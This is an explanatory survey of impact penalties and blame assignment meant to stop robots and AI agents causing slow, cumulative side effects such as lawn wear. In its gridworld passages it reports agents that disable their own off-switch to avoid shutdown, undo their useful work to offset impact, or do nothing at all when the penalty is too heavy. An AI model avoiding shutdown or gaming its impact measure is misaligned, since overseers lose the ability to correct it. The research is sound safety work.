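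The decay rate is a judgement about how quickly people recover from noise, and the patent does not derive it from evidence. The design also includes judgements about fairness. In one version, a delivery doesn't raise the score of the customer's own property, presumably because the customer asked for it. A noise complaint can raise a property's score, which would help the person who complained but might send the drones over neighbours who hadn't complained. In a flow chart in *Mitigating Noise Exposure to Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021), a later patent on the same invention, the planner also favours routes over properties it classes as insensitive to noise, which can include homes beside railways and busy roads.

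The patents show that the method is technically plausible, but not that Wing's drones use it or that residents would be less annoyed if they did. As described, the database records flights that pass through Wing's planning system, so it would miss Amazon's drones over the same suburb.

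## General penalties for changing the world, tested on slow damage

Wing's designers could give each property a noise score because they knew that noise was the problem. Impact penalties are meant to prevent harms that nobody has foreseen by penalizing any change the robot makes to the world, so that it makes only the changes its task justifies. If this worked for slow damage, a mower would avoid wearing down the grass under its wheels even if nobody at the company had thought of wheel tracks.

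### Reward minus a penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the robot's action, and b is the baseline, the state that s is compared with. The deviation measure d measures how much s differs from b, and the weight β sets how much task reward the robot should give up to avoid that difference.

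The penalty's weight has to separate intended changes from side effects. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A robot crossing a room saves only a moment by walking into a vase, so even a modest penalty should make it go around. The shortcut across the strip of grass saves four seconds, so the planner will choose another route only if the penalty for one crossing outweighs that saving.

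### Three baselines for one strip of grass

The simplest baseline is the starting state, so the robot loses reward for everything that has changed since it began, whatever the cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The robot's only task was to reach a certain square, but it took the dish off the belt on the way because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. On a lawn, the same penalty would favour a robot that kept children off the grass, because any wear they caused would count against the robot.

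The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. Using it avoids penalizing the robot for natural changes, but it can encourage offsetting, in which the robot undoes its own useful work. In another simulation, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The robot took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to restore the outcome of doing nothing, in which the vase breaks. A delivery robot with this baseline might deliver a parcel and then take it back.

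*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At every step, the penalty measures how the world differs from how it would be if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change counts only once, when the robot makes it, so undoing it later brings no gain.

Suppose five passes a day have left 6.3% of the strip bare after 100 days, and a drought has killed another 20% of the grass.

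| Baseline | What the worn strip is compared with | Loss counted against the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The strip on the first day | 26.3 percentage points |
| Inaction from the start | The strip after the drought, with no robot | 6.3 points |
| Stepwise inaction | The strip as it would be without the latest pass | 0.02 points |

The starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the effects of the drought. Only the baseline of inaction from the start measures the damage the robot itself has done, but it requires an estimate of how the strip would look if the robot had never run. An untrodden strip beside the track could provide that estimate, much as an unmined control site does on the seabed.

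The stepwise baseline treats all earlier wear as part of the normal state of the lawn. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem using the example of a robot that opens a front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty with a forecast of later effects applies when the robot opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. Reseeding a worn strip, like closing the door, would reduce the penalty if the baseline were inaction from the start, but not under the stepwise baseline.

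### Three ways to measure a change

A crude deviation measure asks only whether the robot could still return to the baseline state. It gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after one irreversible change the robot has no reason to avoid others. Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the robot can still reach, and how quickly:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N(x; y)]

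d(s; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

N(x; y) is the number of steps from state x to state y, and the maximum is over all the ways the robot could behave. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant states count for less. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with auxiliary goals, which the designer adds only to measure impact. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the robot could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

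penalty = λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here λ is the weight. This formula penalises gains as well as losses, while relative reachability penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage robots from avoiding being switched off, because a robot that avoids shutdown keeps more of its abilities than one that accepts it.

The future-tasks method pays a bonus for staying able to do other things later. It imagines that the robot will get an unknown second task in the same world, which is to reach some particular state:

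bonus = β · D · Σ F(i) · E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the task would take from the present state, and Nᵢ(b) is the number from the baseline state. D equals 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the robot gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been anyway, so the bonus no longer gives it a reason to save the sushi. If nothing in the world is random, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

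The future-tasks method suits slow damage in one respect, because the world doesn't reset before the second task and any harm carries over. But the calculation includes only one future task, and a mower will run thousands of times.

### What the gridworld experiments found

The early tests used gridworlds, which are simulated floors divided into squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each deviation measure. Using the starting state as the baseline led to interference, while using inaction from the start led to offsetting. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoided both problems with the stepwise baseline.

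Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five worlds, where side effects could include pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The method's auxiliary goals were random, so they contained no information about what people wanted, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. But the version that did not forecast later effects still disabled its own off-switch, because the shutdown it was avoiding came a step or two after the action.

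In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-tasks method with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per run, which are acts of interference in the sushi world and side effects elsewhere.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
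| Future tasks without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The bonus for returning to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. The future-tasks method with a baseline had a perfect score, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes and caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for a robot with no extra reward.

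These results support the choice of baseline and measure for sudden harm, but they provide almost no evidence about wear, because a single push breaks the vase or traps the box. The runs were also short, at most 20 steps in the tests by Turner and colleagues, and each began with an undamaged world.

### Newer tests and real robots

No one seems to have published a test of a general impact penalty on a physical robot, even in 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), which used two small wheeled Turtlebots. A penalty for particular harmful states cut the share of such states from 40% to 10%.

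Robots in other recent work learn from accidents one at a time. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes programs for real robots and turns each mistake into a rule for later programs. After one robot turned on the spot and swung its rear into a cabinet, the agent checked the area that every movement of the base would sweep. After another robot hit a camera with its elbow, the agent kept the arm away from the cameras. This works well for collisions, but when robots wear down a lawn, no single crossing looks like a mistake that the agent could turn into a rule.

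Standard benchmarks miss slow damage for a different reason. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), a study of robot navigation, notes that its evaluation doesn't carry changes to the environment over from one trial to the next. A household robot has to keep working in the same home, with whatever changes its earlier actions have made. A mower tested this way would start each trial on an undamaged lawn, so the test wouldn't show wear that builds up over many trials.

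### The first pass and the thousandth

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips in a season and can save four seconds on each by crossing the strip of turf. The turf survives 999 crossings, but the 1,000th kills it. The owner values the turf at 3,000 seconds of the robot's time.

The stepwise baseline compares the strip after a crossing with how it would be if the robot had waited. If the deviation measure counts wear, such as bruised blades or denser soil, the difference is always the wear from one crossing. Spread evenly over the crossings, the penalty is three seconds each. That is less than the four seconds the robot saves by crossing, so it crosses on every trip and kills the turf.

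| Penalty | Crossings | Time saved | Value of turf lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds for every crossing | 1,000 | 4,000 s | 3,000 s | 1,000 s |
| 5 seconds for every crossing | 0 | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Nothing until the last, then 3,000 seconds | 999 | 3,996 s | 0 s | 3,996 s |

No flat penalty gives the best result, because the first crossing and the thousandth need different penalties. A stepwise penalty could assign the right ones if it measured living turf and the robot's model included the wear so far, which the robot needs to distinguish the last crossing from the rest. The penalty would then be zero for each of the first 999 crossings and 3,000 seconds for the thousandth, which kills the turf. Even then, the robot would leave the turf so worn that a single crossing by another company's robot would kill it, so a sensible designer would make the robot stop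 well before 999.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates a very similar robot in a city. The robot learns from people's reactions that crossing grass is mildly harmful and crossing wet grass is severely harmful, with penalties of 5 and 10, compared with 1 for each move. Its state consists of its position, the type of surface and whether there is a puddle, so the penalty is the same however worn the grass already is. The paper defines side effects as "immediate", which excludes a track that appears after a season.

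As with aircraft noise, a flat penalty per pass works if the harm is proportional to the number of passes, but not if the harm has a threshold or each pass does more harm than the last.

### Grass that could still grow back

Relative reachability has a different weakness. If the discount factor is 1, it measures only whether the robot can reach a state, however long that takes. It therefore records no loss for a half-bare strip of grass that would regrow if the robot stayed away. The calculation is based on the fact that the robot could leave the grass alone, even though the robot will return the next morning.

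The penalty appears only when recovery becomes impossible, for example because the soil is too compacted for roots. If the robot's model describes the turf as either alive or dead, half of its states have living turf. When the turf can no longer recover, those states all become unreachable at once, and the deviation jumps from 0 to 0.5.

A lower discount factor increases the penalty for slow recovery, but the result depends heavily on the length of a step. Suppose the strip needs 100 days of rest. With a factor of 0.99 and steps of one day, the reachability of an intact strip falls from 1 to 0.37. With the same factor and steps of one second, 100 days is 8.64 million steps, and reachability is practically zero. The same strip can therefore count as unharmed, partly harmed or permanently lost depending on the discount factor and step length, neither of which describes the grass.

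Attainable utility preservation can miss the damage if no auxiliary goal depends on grass. A delivery robot's auxiliary goals might be to reach each door on the street and each charging point. It can reach them just as well over bare ground, so the penalty is zero. If the bare track is firmer and faster, the penalty becomes positive, but only because the formula also counts improvements in the robot's ability to reach its goals.

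Random auxiliary goals reduce this problem because a goal that assigns a random value to every state will usually give living and dead turf different values. This works only if the state includes the turf. A gridworld's states cover every object that matters, but a delivery robot's map may contain only paths, obstacles and addresses.

Even when the robot's map includes turf, these methods protect the robot's abilities, not people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to care for people, makes this objection to both attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method. For example, people may need a lawn to play football on, but a robot does not. The designer could define the auxiliary goals from the point of view of the people who use the park, but would then have to know who they are and what they do there.

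### Harm beyond the horizon

Discounting also directly reduces the weight given to late harm. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward or penalty that arrives k steps from now by γ^k. The table shows the discounted value of a harm of 100 that arrives after 1,000 steps.

| Discount factor | Present weight of the harm | Steps until a harm counts half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 69 |
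| 0.996 | 1.8 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 37 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 90 | 6,931 |

With a factor of 0.99, a robot should accept the harm of 100 in exchange for an immediate gain of 0.005. Raising the factor to 0.999 makes the same harm count about 8,500 times as much.

If each step lasts one second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes, while a strip that goes bare after 100 days does so after 8.64 million steps. For that loss to keep half its weight, the discount factor would have to be about 0.99999992. Factors this close to 1 make learning difficult. In the crate world, Turner and colleagues got the best results at about 0.996, and performance declined as the factor approached 1 because the robot needed more experience to estimate its auxiliary goals.

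Longer time steps help more than a higher discount factor. With steps of one day and a factor of 0.99, a harm of 100 that arrives after 100 days still counts as 37. A robot could use one planner with day-long steps to set how often it crosses the grass, and another with steps of a fraction of a second to steer.

### Longer forecasts

An impact penalty can count a delayed harm at the moment of the action that causes it. The software simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, then compares these simulations, called rollouts. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues included all future steps but discounted them. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight.

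Longer rollouts make slow damage look even more harmless here, because they give the grass more time to regrow. In both methods, the simulated robot takes one action and then does nothing for the rest of the rollout, so it crosses the grass only once. The crossing destroys 0.02% of the grass at first, but after 100 days of regrowth only 0.007% is still missing.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, criticise these rollouts with the example of a robot that jumps but can't plan its landing. They suggest letting the simulated robot continue with its current policy. On the lawn, a robot that keeps crossing five times a day would then leave the strip 6.3% bare after 100 days, or 63% bare with 50 crossings a day, compared with no damage if it stayed away. But a penalty for the whole forecast at every crossing would count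 the same future damage hundreds of times, so the designer would have to divide the penalty among the crossings.

The forecast also needs a model of wear, which may be hard to get. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk on real hardware and gradually wore holes in its feet. According to the paper, such effects are hard to simulate and often hard for designers to anticipate. Wear on turf and soil is probably harder to model than wear on a plastic foot.

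### A stored total of the damage

A robot with a record of past crossings can take them into account when planning the next one. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this idea in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), on harm that depends on a whole run. Their simulated robot pushes a box across a floor partly covered by a rug. Dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counts as mild harm, and dirtying more counts as severe. The robot can avoid the harm by going around the rug or wrapping the box, but both take extra effort.

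The robot's ordinary state doesn't include how much of the rug is dirty, so the researchers added a small memory with eight possible values, which changes as the robot moves. The software learned from 75 labelled runs how the memory should change and which final values meant harm. It predicted the type of harm correctly in 91% of the test runs.

They then planned the robot's route with this memory and compared this approach with an earlier method that penalises each step separately. The "slack" is how much worse the robot is allowed to do its main task to avoid harm.

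| Slack | Penalty for each step | Planner with memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | Severe harm in about 95% of runs with a learned penalty | No solution |
| 20% | Severe harm in about 95% of runs | No harm |
| 25% | Severe harm in about 95% of runs | No harm |

The earlier step-by-step method failed even with a perfect model of the harm, although with that model and 15% slack it caused mostly mild harm. The comparison isn't entirely fair to step-by-step penalties, because the method also divided the slack among the steps, so it could never use enough slack at once for an action such as wrapping the box. But in a second simulation, where a car splashed through puddles, the planner with memory again avoided all the harm, while the step-by-step method avoided almost none.

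To track wear on a lawn, a robot needs a memory that lasts longer than one run. It could store an estimate, D, of the share of turf that is bare and update it with the accumulation model, adding 0.02% for each crossing and subtracting 1% of D each night. This would take only a position record and the two rates from field trials, with no turf sensor. An occasional photograph could correct the estimate.

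Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, warn that adding such details to the state can make the main task much harder to plan. Tracking ten levels of wear for one strip multiplies the number of states by ten. Doing so for 20 strips multiplies it by 10²⁰, so a planner could not list every state and would need an approximation.

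One approach avoids a larger state by training a neural network to classify a complete record of the robot's states and actions as harmful or not. Nobody has to write a formula for the harm, but the network needs labelled examples. For the rug, 75 runs take little time to simulate. If each example is a whole season on a lawn, the company would have to watch 75 lawns for a season, and some would have to be ruined to provide the harmful examples.

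### A budget for lifetime impact

A budget sets a limit on the total harm instead of a price for each act. In its standard form, which Low and colleagues describe, the robot maximises its discounted reward subject to

E[Σ γ^t · c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ B

Here c measures the harm at step t, and B is the budget. The discount makes this constraint unsuitable as a lifetime limit. If the robot does one unit of harm at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so a budget of 100 would allow that harm indefinitely. The limit also applies to the expected total, so some lawns could end up much worse than the average.

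Removing the discount gives a true lifetime budget. This is appropriate for damage that never heals, such as the removal of seabed nodules, but too crude for grass. A budget of 1,825 crossings a year allows five a day, which would leave the strip at most 10% bare. But a robot that makes 50 a day would use up the budget in 37 days and leave the strip 31% bare.

The budget should therefore refill as the grass recovers. The stored estimate D already tracks this, since it rises with every crossing and falls every night. A rule that forbids crossings while D is above 10% would let the robot cross again once the grass had recovered enough.

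### Charges that rise with the damage

A rising charge uses the same record but lets the robot cross when the trip is worth it. Let H(D) be the harm from having a share D of the strip bare. The charge for one crossing is the harm it adds:

charge = H(D + a) − H(D)

If nothing heals, these charges add up to the total harm, so all the harm is counted once. Suppose H(D) = c · D², so that twice as much bare ground is four times as bad. The charge for a crossing is then about 2 · c · a · D, which is ten times as large when the strip is 10% bare as when it is 1% bare.

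The designer could set c so that the penalty reaches four seconds when the strip is 10% bare. The robot would take the shortcut when less than 10% was bare and go around when more was. Even if it made 50 trips a day, the strip would settle at about 10% bare, where regrowth makes up for five crossings a day. The other 45 trips would each take four seconds longer, adding three minutes a day in total.

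On surfaces where the first few passes do most of the harm, the penalty should fall rather than rise as damage grows, so that the robot keeps to a track that is already ruined.

### Somebody still has to name the grass

The stored total, the refilling budget and the rising charge all deal with slow damage, but each needs a number for the state of the turf. To supply it, someone must realise that turf matters, measure how fast it wears and decide how much wear is acceptable. A designer who knew all that could write a penalty for worn turf directly. These fixes therefore give up much of the original aim of preventing harms that nobody had listed.

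The supporters' best reply is that a general penalty requires a less specific list. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that defining possible future tasks is simpler than defining side effects. If the tasks include every state the world could be in, the designer doesn't need to think of football or picnics. Turner and colleagues similarly found that the auxiliary goals didn't have to include the goal people cared about. This is a good reply for a robot with a rich model of its surroundings, but if the model leaves out the turf, no choice of future tasks will protect the turf.

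The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine software that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a mower cuts every blade on the lawn but bruises only a few under its wheels, so a penalty for any change to the grass would mostly penalise mowing. A measure that ignores height and counts only dead turf solves this, but choosing it again requires a judgement about which changes matter.

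### The cost to useful work

Any penalty strong enough to prevent harm will probably also prevent some useful work. In the simulated city with grass, a robot that had no information about side effects averaged 36 units per trip, while one that learned to avoid them averaged 49. Some harm was unavoidable there, and the second robot had to take long detours to reduce it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for software agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. With a penalty for such harm, it occurred in 24.1% of the favours designed to tempt the agents, down from 43.9%. But the share of favours they granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same amount. The paper also tested automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions, which seemed to help the agents choose safer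 ways to do a favour instead of refusing. A weekly photograph of the worn strip might similarly help a mower vary its route while still cutting the whole lawn.

How much work a robot should give up to avoid harm depends partly on whose interests come first. In the rug experiment, the slack limits the loss to the robot's task, and the robot avoids harm only within that limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses this order and requires the effect on the people concerned to be acceptable before the robot's own objective has any influence. Under the first ordering, a robot with a small slack would damage a strip of public park to meet a delivery deadline.

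For some robots, doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which would crash if its software stopped acting. Designers could use a policy they know to be safe as the baseline instead of inaction, though writing one takes time and isn't always possible. For a self-driving truck, the most useful baseline might be an ordinary human driver. The penalty would then measure only the extra wear from precise steering, not the wear any truck would cause.

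The weight is also hard to set. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, a robot with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the run and any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. Lindner and colleagues note that the useful range of weights can be very small, so a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps may go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while software agents are in use, raising it after each observed harm and lowering it when no harm is observed. On a lawn that looks fine for the first few weeks, this rule would keep lowering the weight while the damage built up.

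## Robot teams that learn which member caused shared damage

Suppose ten robots each cross the same floor once a day, and the floor fails if there are more than eight crossings in a day. Each robot's owner can truthfully say that the floor would have failed without their robot, because the other nine would still have crossed it, even though the ten robots together caused the failure.

The single-robot penalties in the previous section measure what changes when one robot acts, so they would be zero here. A penalty on the whole group does capture the damage, but it is hard to divide that penalty so that each robot can learn from its share.

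### Two simple ways to divide the penalty

Let the joint penalty G be 100 points if the floor fails and zero otherwise. A standard method called the difference reward charges each robot for its own marginal effect:

Dᵢ = G(all robots) − G(all robots except i)

| Robots crossing | Joint penalty | Charge to each robot that crosses | Total charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
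| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With nine crossings, the robots' charges add up to nine times the damage, and with ten they are all zero. A fleet that starts with eight crossings will stay there, because a ninth robot would be charged 100 for crossing. A fleet that starts with ten also has no reason to change, because no robot can lower its charge by staying away.

The obvious alternative is to deduct 10 points from each of the ten robots whenever the floor fails. Robots that learn by trial and error sometimes vary their behaviour, so suppose each one stays away at random on 1% of days. One robot's choice then affects whether the floor fails only if exactly one of the other nine stays away, which happens on about 8% of days (9 · 0.99⁸ · 0.01). In 1,000 days, a robot would stay away on about ten days, and the floor would still fail on about nine of them.

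The signal is also too weak. By staying away, the robot reduces the expected damage by 8.3 points but its own expected penalty by only 0.8, so it will keep crossing if crossing earns it 2 points.

### Responsibility without a decisive robot

Computer scientists have worked on definitions of responsibility that assign some to each participant even when no single participant's choice decided the outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) propose that a participant's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other choices that would have to change before that participant's choice became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies this to an 11–0 vote. Five voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

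In the floor example, only one other robot would have to stay away for a given robot's presence to decide whether the floor breaks, so each robot has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The ten degrees add up to 5 rather than 1, so they can't serve directly as shares of one penalty. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead defines a robot as responsible if some group that includes it is enough to guarantee the harm, but the same group without it is not. Nine robots are enough to break the floor and eight are not, so all ten are responsible.

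In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which averages a member's marginal effect over every order in which the members could have joined. Whichever robot crosses ninth adds all the harm, and each robot is ninth in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 10 points. Unlike the equal split, this method assigns nothing to a robot that stays away, so a robot avoids its 10 points by leaving. However, an exact calculation has to consider every possible subgroup, and there are 1,024 for ten robots and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

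### How blame assignment works

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents RECON, a less computationally demanding method for robots that have separate tasks and do negligible harm alone but cause side effects together. Each robot's task reward and movements depend only on its own state and actions. The robots do not know about the side effects in advance. These effects are undesirable, but they are not catastrophic and do not prevent the robots from completing their tasks.

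Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central program then estimates the joint penalty for all these plans together. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the program gives each robot a score and divides the penalty in proportion to the scores:

bᵢ = ½ · [R\* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

R is the current joint penalty, and Rᵢ is the lowest joint penalty robot i could have achieved while the others stayed as they were. R\* is a scaling constant, ε is a tiny number, and Bᵢ is robot i's share of the blame.

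To find Rᵢ, the program compares the current situation with alternatives that differ only in features relevant to the harm. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves may block a narrow corridor that people need. The program calculates what the penalty would have been if one robot had carried a small shelf or none. It keeps details such as the robot's position fixed. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that varying them can lead to incorrect blame.

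On the floor, no robot can lower the penalty alone, so R − Rᵢ is zero for all ten. The constant gives them equal scores, so each receives 10 penalty points instead of none. But the constant also shrinks real differences between robots. If R\* is the largest possible joint penalty, no robot's score can be more than about twice another's. On a day when nine of the ten robots crossed, the formula would assign 10.5 points to each robot that crossed and 5.3 to the one that stayed away.

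The program attaches each share of blame to the robot's own state, such as "carrying a large shelf in a corridor". The robot then plans again, keeping only the actions that are good enough for its task and choosing from those the ones with the least blame.

This lets every robot plan separately, but a robot's own state doesn't include how many others are in the corridor, so its penalty is the same whether the corridor is crowded or empty. Ten identical robots with identical penalties would probably all keep crossing or all stop, although only two need to stop.

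### What the tests found

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots handling food near smelly bins, and warehouse robots moving shelves. They tested teams of 10 to 100 robots, with five maps for each setting. RECON consistently resulted in smaller penalties than either the difference reward or a "considerate" reward, which makes a robot weigh its effects on others.

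They also varied how many members of a 25-robot team received new plans, from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots assigned the most blame. Giving new plans to a minority often reduced the harm considerably. Some harm could remain even when every robot had a new plan, because completing the task took priority over avoiding harm. When comparing team sizes, they gave new plans to half the robots, since changing every robot's plan would be impractical in a large fleet.

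The final version, *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, appeared at a robotics conference in 2025. The table adds the comparison methods' results from the paper's test with two Turtlebots, and the time each method took to plan for 100 simulated robots. The RECON figures are for a version that also predicts penalties for situations the program has not yet evaluated.

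| Method | Harmful states with two real robots | Planning time, warehouse | Planning time, kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mitigation | 40% | – | – |
| Difference reward | 39% | 10 min | 174 min |
| Considerate reward | 47% | 9 min | 121 min |
| RECON | 10% | 19 min | 288 min |

The difference reward barely helped, and a likely reason is that the method compared the robots' behaviour with unsuitable alternatives. The floor puzzle doesn't explain the result. With two robots, either one can prevent a joint harm by itself, so each robot's marginal effect isn't zero.

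None of the simulations tested a failure threshold like the floor's. The joint penalty rose with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so each additional robot added less to it than the one before. Such a penalty suits a corridor that is already blocked, but not a floor that holds for eight crossings and fails on the ninth.

### Choosing actions together

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that does not divide blame among robots. It puts robots that can jointly cause harm into small groups. One member of each group stores a table of the expected harm from every combination of the group's actions. At each step, the robots discard actions that would set back their own tasks too much, then exchange messages to find the least harmful combination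 of the remaining actions.

Such a table could solve the floor puzzle because it can record that eight crossings are safe and nine are not. The robots can then agree on which two should stay away. But ten robots with two choices each have 1,024 possible combinations, and 30 robots have more than a billion. The method therefore assumes that only a few robots contribute to any one harm.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in simulation with four to seven robots. In one task, robots pushed boxes across floors that became noisy when neighbouring robots pushed at the same time. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, while dividing the penalty equally removed about 50%. The coordinated robots lost an average of 2.6% of their task performance, compared with 9.5% under the equal split. With seven robots on larger floors, coordination removed 90% of the side effects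 but reduced task performance by 36%.

The penalties are meant to come from people who approve or disapprove of combinations of actions, with software extending their answers to new situations. The box-pushing robots learned more from questions about random situations than from questions about their usual routes, which never included many of the harmful combinations. But people can only disapprove of harm they can see or predict at the time, and the method assumes that side effects happen immediately.

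### Weighing the interests of others

The "considerate" reward in these comparisons comes from Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. In their proposal, a robot receives extra reward at the end of its task according to how well others can do afterwards:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the robot's own reward, and V(s′) is the future reward another person or machine can expect from the state s′ that the robot leaves behind. P(V) is the probability that V describes that person or machine correctly, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ weight the robot's own reward and the rewards of others. Another version counts only losses to others, and a third protects their options, meaning the skills they can still use. This approach addresses the objection that general impact penalties protect only the robot's own abilities.

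In one simulation, two agents needed the same key to finish their tasks. The considerate agent weighted its own score by α₁, set at 1, and the other agent's score by α₂. When α₂ exceeded 1/90 (about 0.011), it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the other's from −123 to −33. When α₂ exceeded 1, it let the other agent go first, which shifted 8 points to that agent without improving the total.

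In another example, a garden's owner loses 20 points whenever someone takes a shortcut through it. An agent that gives the owner's interests no weight takes the shortcut. With a weight of 1 it goes around, and with a weight of 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route. The result depends heavily on weights that somebody has to choose, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may not be on comparable scales.

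The method doesn't solve the floor puzzle because only one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies. If one considerate robot stayed off the floor, the other nine would still cross it, so staying away would help nobody.

### Successors in 2026

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides a joint penalty among robots by calculating how much a small change in each robot's action would affect the team's worst violation of a shared limit. The calculation traces effects through the whole simulated run, so it can include an action that causes a violation several steps later.

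Measuring how far the team exceeds a limit would also help with the floor. Ten crossings exceed the limit by two and nine exceed it by one, so each robot that stays away reduces the excess. A penalty that depends only on whether the floor fails would be the same for nine crossings as for ten.

In one test, three simulated robots pushed a shared package around an obstacle. Only one robot needs to push sideways, but if all three receive equal blame, they may all correct course in conflicting ways and get stuck. SafeDiSTL, which divides the blame, delivered the package without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of runs, compared with 7.0% for a similar method that didn't. With three obstacles, the figures were only 3.5% and 2.2%.

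A traffic simulation is closer to the problem of shared wear. Six controllers released vehicles into a central area that could hold about 8,800 before congestion set in. Under SafeDiSTL, vehicles completed 71% as many trips as under controllers with no limit, but the area was over the limit for only 0.3% as long. Two other methods prevented overloading about as well, but vehicles completed only 48% and 43% as many trips as under controllers with no limit.

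The method penalizes a violation only if it is worse than any earlier one in the run, so a second overload of the same size adds no penalty, even if it doubles the wear. It also measures the size of a robot's influence but not its direction, so it can assign as much blame to an action that relieves the problem as to one that worsens it. Zheng and colleagues have not tested the method on real robots.

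Other recent work addresses parts of the problem. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent adjusts how much weight it gives safety based on the violations it observes, without a central program dividing the penalty. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) have robots work out together which priorities apply. For example, several underwater robots may need to form a ring and measure the water at the same time to tell a coral zone, where avoiding disturbance comes first, from an area of strong eddies. The method, tested with five mobile robots, identifies the right priorities but doesn't assign blame for harm.

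### Rival fleets and late damage

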